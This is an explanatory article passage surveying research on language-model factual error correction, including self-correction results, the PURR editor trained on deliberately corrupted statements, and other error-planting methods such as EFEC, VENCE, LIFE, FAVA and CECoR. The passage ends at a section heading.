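Self-correction works much better when a model can check its answer directly. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested it on logic puzzles where the model must find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula. Such a combination is hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%.

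The gains were usually smaller on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, so its accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. DeepSeek V3.1 improved more, from 13.5% to 20.0%. Most factual claims are probably more like these questions than the logic puzzles because, as with Messi's birthday, the sentence alone doesn't reveal the error.

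Better models may also be less able to correct the errors they still make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors that resist correction. The comparison covers only a few older models, but if the pattern holds more generally, a more accurate generator benefits less from self-revision because it has fewer errors to correct and corrects a smaller share of them.

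A model may also be worse at correcting its own text than someone else's. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes earlier work by Tsui, who called this the "self-correction blind spot" and found that adding the word "Wait" to the prompt could restore the model's ability to correct itself. Tsui traced the problem to a shortage of examples of self-correction in the data used to train models to follow instructions. If so, part of the benefit of a separate editor may come from presenting the text as another writer's. RARR's prompts happen to do this by addressing the writer of the passage as "you".

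### Do small editors still save money?

A cheap commercial model such as GPT-4o-mini can now edit well from a prompt. All three model judges in Zhu and colleagues' test preferred its corrections to those of the smallest trained editor. In 2023, Chen and colleagues had argued that only the largest and most expensive models at the time could edit well this way.

Systems that check each claim separately are still slow. FactCorrector's critic compares every claim with every passage. If an answer contains seven claims and the search returns three passages for each, there are up to 21 passages, so the critic could need 7 × 21 = 147 language model calls before any rewriting begins, and more if the process repeats.

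*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, August 2026) describes a similar system that was even slower than RARR, taking about 60 seconds per summary. Two models scored how strongly evidence from the source article, Wikipedia and the web contradicted each claim, and a third model corrected claims with a high average score. Of the 100 summaries in the test, 57 contained a planted error, but the system changed only a few. It raised the average factuality score of the 57 summaries with planted errors from 67 to 69 out of 100, and that of the whole set from 81 to 82. When a Llama model replaced the third model, the system made no edits.

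Human ratings were more favourable, but they are hard to reconcile with so few changes. On 50 of the summaries, the average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. If the system had edited one summary in ten, the edited summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points to produce that increase.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make the most direct comparison with a small editor. They trained a five-billion-parameter editor on VELI5, and it corrects a text in a single call. Its relative gain on VELI5 averaged 0.19 across the four grading models, compared with 0.32 for FactCorrector, so it achieved more than half of the improvement with a tiny fraction of the calls.

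But a single prompt to one of the larger models, given search results for the question, averaged 0.28, and like a small editor it needs only one call to edit. The small editor therefore saves money only if each call has a lower price, which matters most to someone who corrects many texts or wants to run the editor on their own hardware. Small editors may have even less advantage over the best models of late 2026, which none of these studies tested as editors.

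## How does PURR train an editor on corrupted text?

PURR (Petite Unsupervised Research and Revision) is a small editor that does the same task as RARR with far less computing power. In 2023, Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of statements, one correct and the other a copy with planted errors, along with web passages that show which is right. "Unsupervised" means nobody wrote or corrected these texts by hand. A search engine and a large language model produced all of them from about 6,000 questions.

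### From a question to a training pair

One question is who will be the new coach of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. A search engine returns web pages, a program cuts the top ones into passages, and a ranking model scores each passage for relevance to the question. Up to four high-scoring passages become the evidence for the example. According to one, the Lions named Dan Campbell head coach on 20 January 2021. According to another, he has 23 years of experience in the National Football League (NFL), 12 as a coach and 11 as a player.

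Chen and colleagues keep the other passages as "hard negatives". These are less relevant to the question, but because they come from the same search, they are harder to tell from real evidence than random text would be.

OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 then summarises the relevant passages, and this summary is the clean statement, *y*. For the Lions, it gives Campbell's new job, the date and all three figures. Chen and colleagues inspected summaries by hand and found them highly faithful to the passages, but they don't report how many contained mistakes. Any mistake would train the editor to write something the evidence doesn't support.

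Finally, text-davinci-003 turns *y* into a corrupted statement, *x*. Its prompt contains examples of the kinds of error that Chen and colleagues had seen in generated text: wrong dates, wrong entities, swapped roles and wrong quantities. In the Lions statement, "head coach" becomes "assistant coach", the 23 years of experience become 19, and the 11 years as a player become 7. The false figures still add up (12 + 7 = 19), so an editor can't find the error by checking the arithmetic and has to compare the statement with the evidence.

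Some corruptions use only names that the evidence contains. A statement about nervous laughter mentions a study by Stanley Milgram and a theory by the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran, and the corrupted version swaps the two names. In another statement, the California Gold Rush began when John Sutter's carpenter, James Marshall, discovered gold. The corrupted version makes Sutter the carpenter. An editor that only checked whether each name appeared in the evidence would miss both errors.

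A language model writes each claim in PURR's training data by summarising evidence passages, so the passages contain the right correction whenever the summary is faithful. This makes nearly every pair of claim and evidence usable for training, but PURR is trained on almost no examples where the evidence lacks the answer. In ordinary use, the claim comes first, and a search may or may not find evidence about it.

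### Reading four passages at once

The editor is T5-large, an existing language model with 770 million parameters, about 700 times smaller than the version of PaLM that RARR uses. T5 has an encoder, which converts the input into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and a decoder, which uses these numbers to write the output piece by piece.

PURR must compare a statement with several passages. The simplest way is to join everything into one long input, as the older editor EFEC does. But an encoder compares every word piece in its input with every other, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. Four passages of 250 word pieces each make an input of 1,000 word pieces, which requires 1,000² = 1,000,000 comparisons.

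Chen and colleagues instead use fusion-in-decoder, a method that Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, developed for answering questions. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with a copy of the statement. The decoder then reads all the results at once:

*y* = decoder([encoder(*x*, *e*₁); encoder(*x*, *e*₂); encoder(*x*, *e*₃); encoder(*x*, *e*₄)])

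Here *e*₁ to *e*₄ are the four passages. Ignoring the statement, the encoder now makes only 4 × 250² = 250,000 comparisons. The reduction grows with the number of passages, and Izacard and Grave used as many as 100.

The order of the passages doesn't affect the output, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out. PURR makes a single edit using all the evidence at once, while RARR works through the passages one by one.

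Training adjusts the model to give the clean statement a high probability, given the corrupted one and the evidence, *E*. Because the decoder writes one piece at a time, this probability is a product:

*P*(*y* | *x*, *E*) = product over pieces *i* of *P*(*y*ᵢ | earlier pieces of *y*, *x*, *E*)

At most positions, the right next word is the one in *x*. The published part of the Lions statement has 31 words, and the corruption changes only three of them. Training therefore rewards copying *x* except where the evidence supports a different word, which probably explains much of why PURR makes so few changes when it edits.

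Each training example has exactly four passages. If a question has fewer than four relevant ones, random hard negatives fill the remaining places. The Lions example lists three relevant passages, so it would get one negative. Chen and colleagues found that the negatives helped PURR disregard irrelevant evidence later, although they don't say by how much.

### What the training data cost

The whole set cost about $250, or about four cents a pair. Mishra and colleagues paid $3.50 per response, and at that rate 6,000 examples would have cost $21,000. Chen and colleagues trained the editor on 90% of the pairs and used the rest to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

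OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, prices text-davinci-003 at $20 per million tokens (word pieces), so four cents bought about 2,000 tokens. A prompted edit using the same model and number of tokens would also have cost four cents. At that price, about 6,250 prompted edits would have cost as much as PURR's training data, not counting the cost of training and running PURR.

Chen and colleagues chose text-davinci-003 so that others could easily replicate their work, but OpenAI shut the model down in January 2024, less than eight months after the paper appeared. Researchers can no longer regenerate the data with that model, though they could follow the same steps with a newer one.

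### Results

Chen and colleagues tested PURR on the three kinds of text that Gao and colleagues had used for RARR and scored the edits by attribution, preservation and F1_AP, which combines the two.

| Passages | Score | EFEC | RARR | PURR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Attribution before | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| | Attribution after | 63.9 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
| | Preservation | 39.6 | 89.6 | 91.0 |
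| | F1_AP | 48.5 | 67.2 | 72.2 |
| StrategyQA | Attribution before | 37.2 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| | Attribution after | 58.2 | 44.6 | 47.1 |
| | Preservation | 31.0 | 89.9 | 92.0 |
| | F1_AP | 40.4 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| QReCC | Attribution before | 18.4 | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| | Attribution after | 47.2 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| | Preservation | 39.0 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| | F1_AP | 42.7 | 42.2 | 47.7 |

PURR raised attribution about one and a half times as much as RARR did and changed less of the text. Its F1_AP was the highest on all three sets, and also higher than that of the unedited texts, which would score 61.9, 53.9 and 28.8. The two systems' starting scores differ slightly because PURR finds its own evidence. On QReCC, that evidence supported a little less of the original text than RARR's did, but PURR still ended with a higher score.

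EFEC improved attribution the most but kept less than 40% of the text. *Factuality and Large Language Models* (Chen, 2023), a dissertation that includes the PURR experiments, suggests that EFEC cuts answers short because it was trained on single sentences. PURR's training examples are usually longer, so part of its lead over EFEC may come from their length rather than from how the errors were introduced, but no experiment separates these effects.

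Each test set has only 150 passages and the scores come without margins of error, so PURR's 2.7-point lead over RARR on StrategyQA could be due to chance. All the scores are automated, whereas Gao and colleagues also had people rate RARR's edits. The passages come from two Google models from 2022, and newer models make fewer errors and perhaps different ones.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the edits to the 150 Natural Questions answers into good, bad, unnecessary and huge. EFEC made huge edits to more than 110 answers. RARR made some bad edits, which lowered attribution. PURR made almost no huge edits and no unnecessary ones, and more good edits than EFEC or RARR. The counts appear only in a bar chart. Apart from EFEC's huge edits, no bar seems to rise far above 30, so even PURR probably made good edits to at most about a quarter of the answers.

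The automatic categories don't always match Chen and colleagues' own view of an edit. One answer said that the United States stopped printing two-dollar bills in 1966 because vending machines wouldn't accept them. PURR replaced that reason with one from the evidence, that most goods cost less than a dollar. Chen and colleagues present this as a correct revision, but it raised attribution only from 0.61 to 0.84, too little to count as a good edit under the automatic categories.

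Another answer placed the first captive orca, Wanda, at the Seattle Aquarium in 1965. PURR changed this to Marineland of the Pacific in 1961. Attribution rose from 0.33 to 0.77 and preservation was 0.77, so the edit counts as good under the automatic definition. But Chen and colleagues use it to illustrate how distracting evidence can mislead the editor. The passages mention Marineland as the employer of the crew that caught Wanda and don't say where she was kept. Marineland did keep her for a short time, so the edit was right even though the evidence didn't fully justify it.

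PURR took two seconds per edit and RARR took 40, so PURR was 20 times as fast. Chen and colleagues describe the difference as "orders of magnitude", and Singh (2023), one of PURR's developers, puts it at more than 100 times in the talk *Editing Models*. Those descriptions fit better if one counts hardware as well as time. If RARR's "dozens" of chips means 24, one edit takes 24 × 40 = 960 chip-seconds, against two seconds on PURR's single, less powerful graphics card.

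### Why a small editor can beat a large one

A common way to train a small model is distillation, in which it learns to imitate a large model's answers on the same task. The small model usually ends up somewhat worse, partly because it also learns the large model's mistakes. If Chen and colleagues had trained PURR on RARR's edits, they could hardly have expected it to do much better than RARR.

PURR avoids this limit because text-davinci-003 only had to summarise some passages and then corrupt the summary, and adding an error is much easier than finding one. To corrupt the figure for Campbell's experience, a model can write almost any number other than 23. To correct it, an editor has to identify that this number is wrong while the 12 beside it is right, find 23 in the evidence, and leave everything else unchanged. Because the clean statement was written first, the training data contains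 the right answer even if text-davinci-003 could not have made the correction itself.

In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to train models to read a text and list all its facts in the format of Wikidata, a large public database. GPT-3.5 could not do this because it lacked Wikidata's names for things and for the relations between them, but it could easily do the reverse and write a text that expressed a given list of facts. They generated 1.8 million pairs of texts and fact lists this way and trained small models on them, the larger of which had 770 million parameters, the same as PURR. These models beat the best earlier system of equal size by 57 points on a 100-point scale when tested on similarly generated texts.

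Models still make mistakes in the easy direction. Josifoski and colleagues checked by hand 50 examples of text that text-davinci-003 had written from lists of facts. The texts expressed only about 78% of the listed facts, and about 15% of the facts in the texts were not on the lists. PURR's summaries come from the same model, though summarising a few passages is probably a simpler task.

More recent models are also better at inserting errors than at finding them. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors into machine learning papers so that a key claim no longer held. Five models then tried to locate the errors, with ten guesses per paper. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 19.8%, although it had inserted the errors in 448 of the 713 papers. The gap is partly due to the test's design, because Xi and colleagues filtered out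 trivial errors. All five models have since been superseded.

In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a language model looked for 450 errors planted in 150 academic papers. It found half of the errors when given one paper at a time, but just 2.8% when given large batches. With large batches, it also reported absurd insertions, such as a "telepathic squirrel", that weren't in any of the papers.

Neither experiment gave the models a passage that stated the right answer. PURR gets such passages, so its task depends more on comparing texts and copying the right words than on knowledge stored in its parameters. Small models can do well under these conditions. On Natural Questions, Izacard and Grave's 770-million-parameter model answered 44.1% of the questions correctly with passages from Wikipedia, while a T5 model with 11 billion parameters answered 36.6% without any passages.

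A model that has memorised more facts can even be worse at following the evidence it is given. In another experiment in the dissertation, Chen replaced the answer in a passage with a different one of the same kind, such as Germany with Taiwan, and asked T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters what the passage said. All of them sometimes gave the original answer, and the larger models did so more often. A small editor may therefore follow the evidence more closely because it has memorised less.

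Chen and colleagues say that PURR also outperforms the model that wrote its corruptions when that model is prompted to edit. Their results table doesn't include this comparison, because text-davinci-003 wrote the corruptions but RARR, the prompted editor, ran on PaLM. The table does show that an editor trained for about $250 can beat a prompted model hundreds of times its size.

### Where PURR fails

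When it edits a text, PURR relies on a search engine and a second T5-large model that writes the search questions. Chen and colleagues examined 20 Natural Questions answers that still had an attribution score below 0.30 after editing. They blamed missing questions for 35% of the failures, the search for 45% and the editor for 5%. The remaining 15% had other causes, such as a text too vague to check or a score that was wrongly low.

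In one search failure, an answer wrongly listed Bryce Dallas Howard as the voice of Cindy Lou Who's mother in the 2018 film *The Grinch*. The search missed a web page with the right name, Rashida Jones, and PURR left the answer unchanged. Chen and colleagues think the questions will be easier to improve than the search.

Zhu and colleagues later found that their own editor, CECoR, did only moderately worse with retrieved evidence than with passages people had selected. However, part of their test used claims based on Wikipedia, where a suitable page is sure to exist. There may be no such page when searching the whole web for evidence on a chatbot's answer.

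The 5% figure probably understates how often the editor is at fault. It is based on one case out of 20, which is statistically compatible with a true share of up to about 25%. PURR also added new errors in cases that Chen and colleagues attributed to other causes. They print one example of each of the four causes, and PURR made the text worse in three of those examples.

In the example of missing questions, an answer about the television series *Legends of Tomorrow* gave the correct air date for the third-season finale, 9 April 2018, but the wrong title. PURR replaced the title with another wrong one and changed the date to 10 October 2017, when the season began. Better questions might have led to the right title, but the date needed no correction.

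Another answer credits "the song" to two writers and says that Helen Shapiro recorded it in 1961, but it never names the song. PURR replaced the writers with two others, Shapiro with the Jackson 5, and 1961 with 1960. Chen and colleagues attribute this failure to the missing context. But an editor that can't identify the song should leave the text unchanged.

The PURR paper blames the editor for only one failure. The original answer said that James Marion Sims performed the first caesarean section in 1846, in the United States. The two evidence passages mentioned a caesarean in Switzerland in 1500 and another in 1610. PURR kept Sims's name but changed the date to 1610, two centuries before his birth, and moved the operation to the United Kingdom, which neither passage mentions. The attribution score rose from 0 to 0.20.

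The training data may explain these edits. The evidence in training examples almost always contains the right replacement, so PURR has little opportunity to learn what to do when it is missing. The kinds of corruption in the prompt also change details without adding new claims. An editor trained on them gets practice in swapping one name or date for another but hardly any in deleting an unsupported sentence.

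Singh writes that PURR is also limited because it looks for a justification for everything and assumes that its sources are trustworthy and don't contradict each other. Chen adds that neither PURR nor RARR can tell a factual claim from an opinion, such as "red is the best color", which needs no evidence.

### Texts that contain no errors

Chen and colleagues describe every training pair as containing at least one planted error. PURR therefore never trains on a text that it should return unchanged, and it could learn to edit every text it receives, including those without errors.

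PURR made no unnecessary edits on Natural Questions, but this is limited reassurance because an edit counts as unnecessary only if the original text's attribution was above 0.9. Attribution averaged 44.8% before editing, so probably only a minority of the answers met that threshold. The count also excludes cases like the *Legends of Tomorrow* date, where PURR changed a correct detail in an answer that had a low score for other reasons.

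One remedy is to leave some clean statements uncorrupted, so that the correct output for those examples is the same as the input.

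## What other ways of planting errors have been used?

PURR learns from statements in which a language model has changed a few details. Other editors learn from cruder damage, such as blanks, or from errors that run through a whole claim. To compare these methods, we can apply each to the same sentence, "The Second Punic War ended in 201 BC," which is an example from *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The war was the second of three between Rome and Carthage, and began in 218 BC.

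### Hiding words

The simplest corruption replaces words with blanks. Thorne and Vlachos (2021) trained the editor EFEC this way in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*. They hid random words in true claims and trained a T5 model to restore them using two Wikipedia passages. Given "The Second Punic War ended in # BC" and a passage with the date, the model should write 201.

Thorne and Vlachos took their claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. FEVER's annotators had taken facts from Wikipedia and altered many of them, so that the evidence supports some claims, contradicts others and doesn't settle the rest. Thorne and Vlachos paired the altered claims with the original facts to make a test set, which later researchers call FECDATA.

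EFEC's training requires no false sentences, but using it requires a separate masker to hide the wrong words. Take the false claim "The Second Punic War ended in 301 BC". If the masker hides "301", the model can fill in 201. If it hides "ended" instead, the model gets "The Second Punic War # in 301 BC" and has no good way to complete it.

The most successful masker was a simple rule that hides every word of the claim that the evidence doesn't contain. Suppose the evidence says that the war lasted from 218 to 201 BC, and the claim says that it "ended in 301 BC". The rule would hide "301", but also correct words such as "ended". If the claim said "ended in 218 BC", the rule would miss the error, because the evidence contains "218".

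Two other maskers used a fact-checking model to identify the words that most affected its verdict. One of them hid more than five word pieces in a row in 15% of claims, which often left too little text to correct the claim. In one case, a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign was rewritten as a claim about her date of birth. The other hid nothing in 41% of claims. Maskers could also hide the wrong words, as when one was given a claim that the film *Ghost* came out in 1994 and hid almost everything except the incorrect year.

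Raters judged that the best version of EFEC properly corrected 40% of a sample of 200 claims. A T5 model trained on human-made pairs of false and true claims corrected 49% with retrieved passages, and 69% with passages that people had selected. Better evidence therefore helped the model more than human-made pairs did. (Gao and colleagues used the version trained on pairs when they compared EFEC with RARR, so its poor scores there don't reflect bad masking.)

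A system that masks and fills only once can't recover from a bad mask. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Converge to the Truth*, therefore repeat the process in a system called VENCE. In each round, VENCE picks a word or name to change, favouring those to which a fact-checking model, the verifier, is most sensitive. It chooses at random whether to replace, insert or delete, and a T5 model trained on blanks proposes any new words. VENCE then compares the new claim with the old one using a score called energy, where lower is better:

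energy = −log P(evidence supports the claim) + awkwardness + number of words changed

A language model measures awkwardness by how improbable it finds each word. The probability of accepting the new claim is

P(accept) = min(1, *r* × exp(old energy − new energy))

where *r* is the chance of proposing the reverse change divided by the chance of proposing this one.

Suppose the verifier gives "301 BC" a 0.02 probability of being supported and "201 BC" a 0.9 probability. If *r* is 1 and both claims are equally fluent, changing 301 to 201 lowers the energy from 3.9 to 1.1, so VENCE always accepts it. Changing 301 to 401 raises the energy by 1, because it alters a word without making the claim better supported. VENCE still accepts this change 37% of the time, but a later round can undo it. Once the date is 201, VENCE would accept a change to 401 only about 2% of the time. After 20 rounds, it returns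 the best version it has accepted.

In one published example, VENCE started from the claim "One True Thing is a German film." It accepted "a drama film" in the third round and "an American drama film" in the sixth, then reached the reference answer, "an American film", in the seventh.

Annotators found that VENCE had corrected the errors in 74.7% of 100 claims, compared with 55.3% for EFEC's method. VENCE's SARI score was 53.6, or 55.0 with a larger verifier, compared with 47.8 for EFEC's method. Part of this gain comes from having a verifier. When Chen, Xu and colleagues generated 20 versions with EFEC's method and used the smaller verifier to pick the best, that method's score rose to 49.2. VENCE's score fell from 53.6 to 39.8 when the verifier's term was removed from the energy.

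VENCE therefore relies heavily on a verifier that classified only about 72% of FEVER claims correctly. Chen, Xu and colleagues also point out that the verifier learned to classify claims, but VENCE uses it to judge which of two claims has more support.

### Swaps and infilling

If the training text contains errors instead of blanks, the editor can learn to find them without a masker. The easiest way to plant errors is with rules. In 2020, Meng Cao and colleagues trained an editor for news summaries on text in which rules had swapped names, numbers, dates or pronouns. These rules could change 201 to 218 but not "ended" to "began", because none of them covered verbs.

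*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the rules with an infilling model, a language model that fills in blanks. A program splits each sentence of a summary into subject, relation and object, and hides one of them. The infilling model then uses the news article to generate possible replacements, ranked by probability. For "The Second Punic War # in 201 BC", where # marks the blank, its top choices might be "ended" and "finished", and "began" might rank lower.

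Balachandran and colleagues assume that correct phrases are the most probable given the article, so they use the suggestions ranked from about fifth to fifteenth as errors. They inspected 500 examples and found that more than 90% of these replacements were false. The others may include harmless rewordings such as "came to a close", which would train an editor to change text that was already correct.

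Balachandran and colleagues also left the summary unchanged in a fifth of the training examples, to teach their editor, FactEdit, when to do nothing. FactEdit still often rewrites correct summaries, so they suggest first running a separate detector and editing only the summaries it flags.

FactEdit, an editor trained on errors made by infilling, was compared with the same type of model trained on rule-based errors. Both editors corrected summaries by BART, and an automatic checker called FactCC scored the results. On summaries of several sentences, the rule-trained editor lowered the score from 75.8 to 50.0, while FactEdit left it almost unchanged at 75.5. On one-sentence summaries, the rule-trained editor lowered the score from 21.9 to 7.0, while FactEdit raised it to 23.9. Scores from a second checker hardly changed with either editor. Two annotators rated the factuality of 20 corrected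 summaries slightly higher for FactEdit, at 3.3 out of 5 against 3.1 for the rule-trained editor.

On BART's summaries, the main benefit of infilling was avoiding the damage the rule-trained editor did. FactEdit improved the summaries of most older and weaker systems much more than BART's.

### A model that learns to make errors

An infilling model is meant to write something true, so its errors are a by-product. He et al. instead trained a model, the corruptor, to write false claims. They call the whole method LIFE, for "learning to inject factual errors".

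The corruptor learns from FEVER's false claims. For example, the rule that masks words not found in the evidence turns "The Second Punic War ended in 301 BC" into "The Second Punic War # in # BC". The corruptor gets the masked claim and the evidence, and has to restore the false claim. The date in the evidence is 201 BC, so the corruptor can succeed only by contradicting the evidence.

He and colleagues then hide random words in true claims and have the corruptor fill them in. In one published result, the corruptor changed the date to 218 BC, and in another, it changed "BC" to "AD". In a third, only "Second" was hidden, but the corruptor also dropped "BC", producing "The Third Punic War ended in 201."

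Three filters remove unusable pairs. The first discards a pair if the corruptor has restored the true claim. The second discards it if the number of single-character edits between the two claims is more than 0.3 times the length of the true one. The example has 37 characters, so the filter allows up to 11 edits, and changing "ended" to "began" takes five. The third discards the pair if a fact-checking model gives a probability above 0.2 that the evidence doesn't settle the false claim.

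Finally, He and colleagues train a T5 model to turn the false claims back into the true ones. The model needs no masker when correcting a text. Bad masks still occur while they build the training data, but these mostly produce pairs that teach the model little or that the filters remove.

Different ways of hiding words suit the two stages. The corruptor learns best when the blanks cover the false words, so the evidence-based rule works well in training. But on the true example, the rule always hides "ended" and never the date, whereas random blanks produce more varied errors. Using the rule in training and random blanks afterwards gave a SARI score of 65.59, compared with 61.30 for the rule in both stages and 60.04 for random blanks in both.

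The score of 65.59 is well above VENCE's 55.0, but below the 74.24 of a T5 model trained on human-made pairs. With fewer than 1,000 training pairs, the corruptor's pairs worked about as well as human ones. LIFE stopped improving at about 4,000 pairs, while the model trained on human pairs kept getting better. He and colleagues suspect that noise in the planted errors is the cause. Another possible cause is that the corruptor repeats a limited range of errors, in which case more pairs would add little.

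SARI scores make the weaker systems look better than they are. A T5 model trained on only eight pairs scored 51.89, about three points below VENCE, but annotators found that it had corrected 5.3% of 50 claims. In the published examples, it returned the false claims unchanged.

The annotators judged that LIFE had corrected 58.7% of the errors, compared with 42.0% for ChatGPT prompted with eight examples. But the evidence supported 90.0% of ChatGPT's claims and only 68.7% of LIFE's. ChatGPT tended to copy extra details from the evidence. When asked to correct "The IPhone 4 is only a computer", it added that Apple had designed and marketed the phone, whereas LIFE wrote only that it was a smartphone. ChatGPT would be the better choice for someone who mainly wants a true sentence, but someone who wants the rest of the text left alone would be better off with LIFE.

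LIFE also had an advantage over ChatGPT because its corruptor was trained on false claims from the same FEVER annotation project as those in the test, so it could learn the annotators' habits.

### Six kinds of error

All the corruptions so far change part of a claim, but generators also add whole sentences that are false or impossible to check. Mishra and colleagues built the training data for their editor, FAVA, around their six types of hallucination so that it would also learn to handle such sentences.

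In one study, ChatGPT rewrote Wikipedia passages as blog posts, speeches, text messages and other genres, and another 5,000 examples were based on questions and answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then inserted errors, one type at a time. When asked for several types at once, ChatGPT confused them. Annotators scored 50 of the finished examples from 0 to 2. Errors inserted one type at a time scored 1.66 for following the definitions of the error types and 1.36 for realism, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for those inserted all at once.

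The table gives made-up examples of how each type of error might affect the passage about the Second Punic War. It also gives each type's share of the planted errors and of the errors that annotators found in answers by Llama 2 70B.

| Type | Possible error | Planted | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | The Second Punic War ended in 218 BC. | 21.2% | 55.7% |
| Relation | The Second Punic War began in 201 BC. | 19.9% | 2.8% |
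| Sentence | Rome and Carthage fought only one war. | 15.3% | 19.9% |
| Invented | The Treaty of Carthalia ended the war. | 14.6% | 9.5% |
| Subjective | It was the most exciting war of antiquity. | 14.1% | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable | Hannibal sang to his elephants at night. | 14.9% | 6.3% |

Mishra and colleagues say the planted types are almost equally common, at about 15% each, but entity and relation errors are each closer to 20%. They report two different breakdowns of natural errors. In one, entity errors make up 48.3% of the total across the three models they studied. In the other, given in an appendix, entity errors make up 28.4% and unverifiable statements 40.3%, with no explanation for the difference. Relation errors are rare in both breakdowns but make up about a fifth of the planted training errors.

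The finished set has 35,074 examples and cost about $3,000. That is nearly nine cents an example, roughly twice what PURR's cost. Passages based on Wikipedia contain 3.1 errors on average. FAVA, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, learns to copy each passage with its errors labelled by type. It writes replacements for entity and relation errors and marks the other four types for removal.

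Mishra and colleagues tested FAVA on biographies, using FActScore, the share of a text's facts that the source supports. FAVA raised the score of ChatGPT's biographies from 66.7 to 70.0, and those of biographies by two weaker models, Alpaca 7B and Alpaca 13B, by 4.4 and 9.3 points. When ChatGPT edited its own biographies, their score fell by 8.1 points without evidence and by 4.0 with it. Its edits to the Alpaca biographies changed their scores by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

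Much of FAVA's success came from the evidence it was given. When it edited Alpaca 13B's biographies, their FActScore rose by only 1.7 points with the top search result and 4.5 with the top five. The gain reached 9.3 points after Mishra and colleagues reranked the results, included the page about the biography's subject, and placed the most relevant passages closest to the text. Deletions alone can raise FActScore, so these gains don't show how often FAVA found the right replacement.

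In a check of 50 outputs, people judged 63.5% of FAVA's edits correct, compared with 17.2% for ChatGPT with evidence.

### Errors in a chain of reasoning

A checker can usually assess each of FAVA's errors separately, even when one takes up a whole sentence. Zhu and colleagues designed CECoR for claims that combine several facts, where the error lies in how the facts fit together. They have GPT-4o-mini split a true claim into steps, corrupt one step, and put the claim back together.

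Take a longer claim about the same war: "The war in which Hannibal crossed the Alps ended in 201 BC, and Rome won it." GPT-4o-mini might split it into four steps of three kinds:

1. QUESTION: In which war did Hannibal cross the Alps? (The Second Punic War.)
2. VERIFY: The Second Punic War ended in 201 BC.
3. VERIFY: Rome won the Second Punic War.
4. PREDICT: Steps 2 and 3 are both true.

A QUESTION step looks up a fact, a VERIFY step checks a statement, and a PREDICT step combines earlier results. Each has its own kind of corruption.

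| Step | Corruption | Possible false claim |
|---|---|---|
| QUESTION | Choose a wrong answer, then write a new question that it does answer | The war in which Rome built its first large fleet ended in 201 BC, and Rome won it. |
| VERIFY | Replace a fact or negate the statement | The war in which Hannibal crossed the Alps ended in 218 BC, and Rome won it. |
| PREDICT | Replace something that the combined facts share | The Third Punic War ended in 201 BC, and Rome won it. |

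A rule-based swap could produce the second claim, but probably not the first. Rome built its first large fleet in the First Punic War, which it also won, but that war ended in 241 BC. The description of the war is reasonable and so is the date, but the combination is false.

Such a claim has more than one right correction. An editor could make a smaller edit by changing the date to 241 BC, but only the original claim about Hannibal counts as correct in the training data. The evidence also belongs to the original claim, so it may not cover the First Punic War. Training on such examples could teach an editor to rewrite a claim to match whatever the evidence is about.

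One of Zhu and colleagues' examples has the same ambiguity. The false claim is that, of the writers José Echegaray and Graham Swift, Echegaray had the "narrower" range of professions. The reference correction changes "narrower" to "wider". A version of CECoR also trained with reinforcement learning changed the name to Swift instead, which is equally correct.

Five filters then keep only corrupted claims that have a suitable length, differ from the original, still require at least two steps of reasoning, read fluently, and contradict the evidence. Some awkward sentences may still get through. In one published corruption, a song "isn't recorded by Fergie that was produced by Polow da Don". An editor could learn to spot an odd negation like this without using the evidence.

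Filtering helped some versions of CECoR much more than others. On claims from HOVER, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the T5 version scored 0.43 with filters and 0.41 without. A one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.34 with filters and 0.25 without, and after reinforcement learning it scored 0.62 and 0.48. Filtering changed SARI by between 0.7 and 4.9 points. Removing LIFE's two main filters had lowered its SARI by 1.5 points.

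Zhu and colleagues also ran several of these systems on FECDATA, a dataset in which people had planted the errors. VENCE, LIFE and this version of CECoR all use the same small T5 model, so differences in their scores mostly reflect their methods and training data.

| System on FECDATA | SARI | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 56.12 | 0.10 |
| VENCE | 51.17 | 0.20 |
| LIFE | 61.35 | 0.45 |
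| CECoR, T5 version | 69.34 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini, eight examples | 71.71 | 0.84 |

The systems rank in the same order on both measures, apart from the unchanged text, which SARI overrates. CECoR scored modestly higher than LIFE with the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote CECoR's training data. CECoR's lead was larger on HOVER, at 0.43 against 0.23, but the test errors there were planted using its own method. Of the systems in the table, GPT-4o-mini had by far the highest judge's score, though it was grading its own corrections.

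LIFE's method seems poorly suited to claims that combine several facts. When Zhu and colleagues gave it retrieved evidence for such claims, none of its corrupted examples passed its own filters.

### Errors that depend on one another

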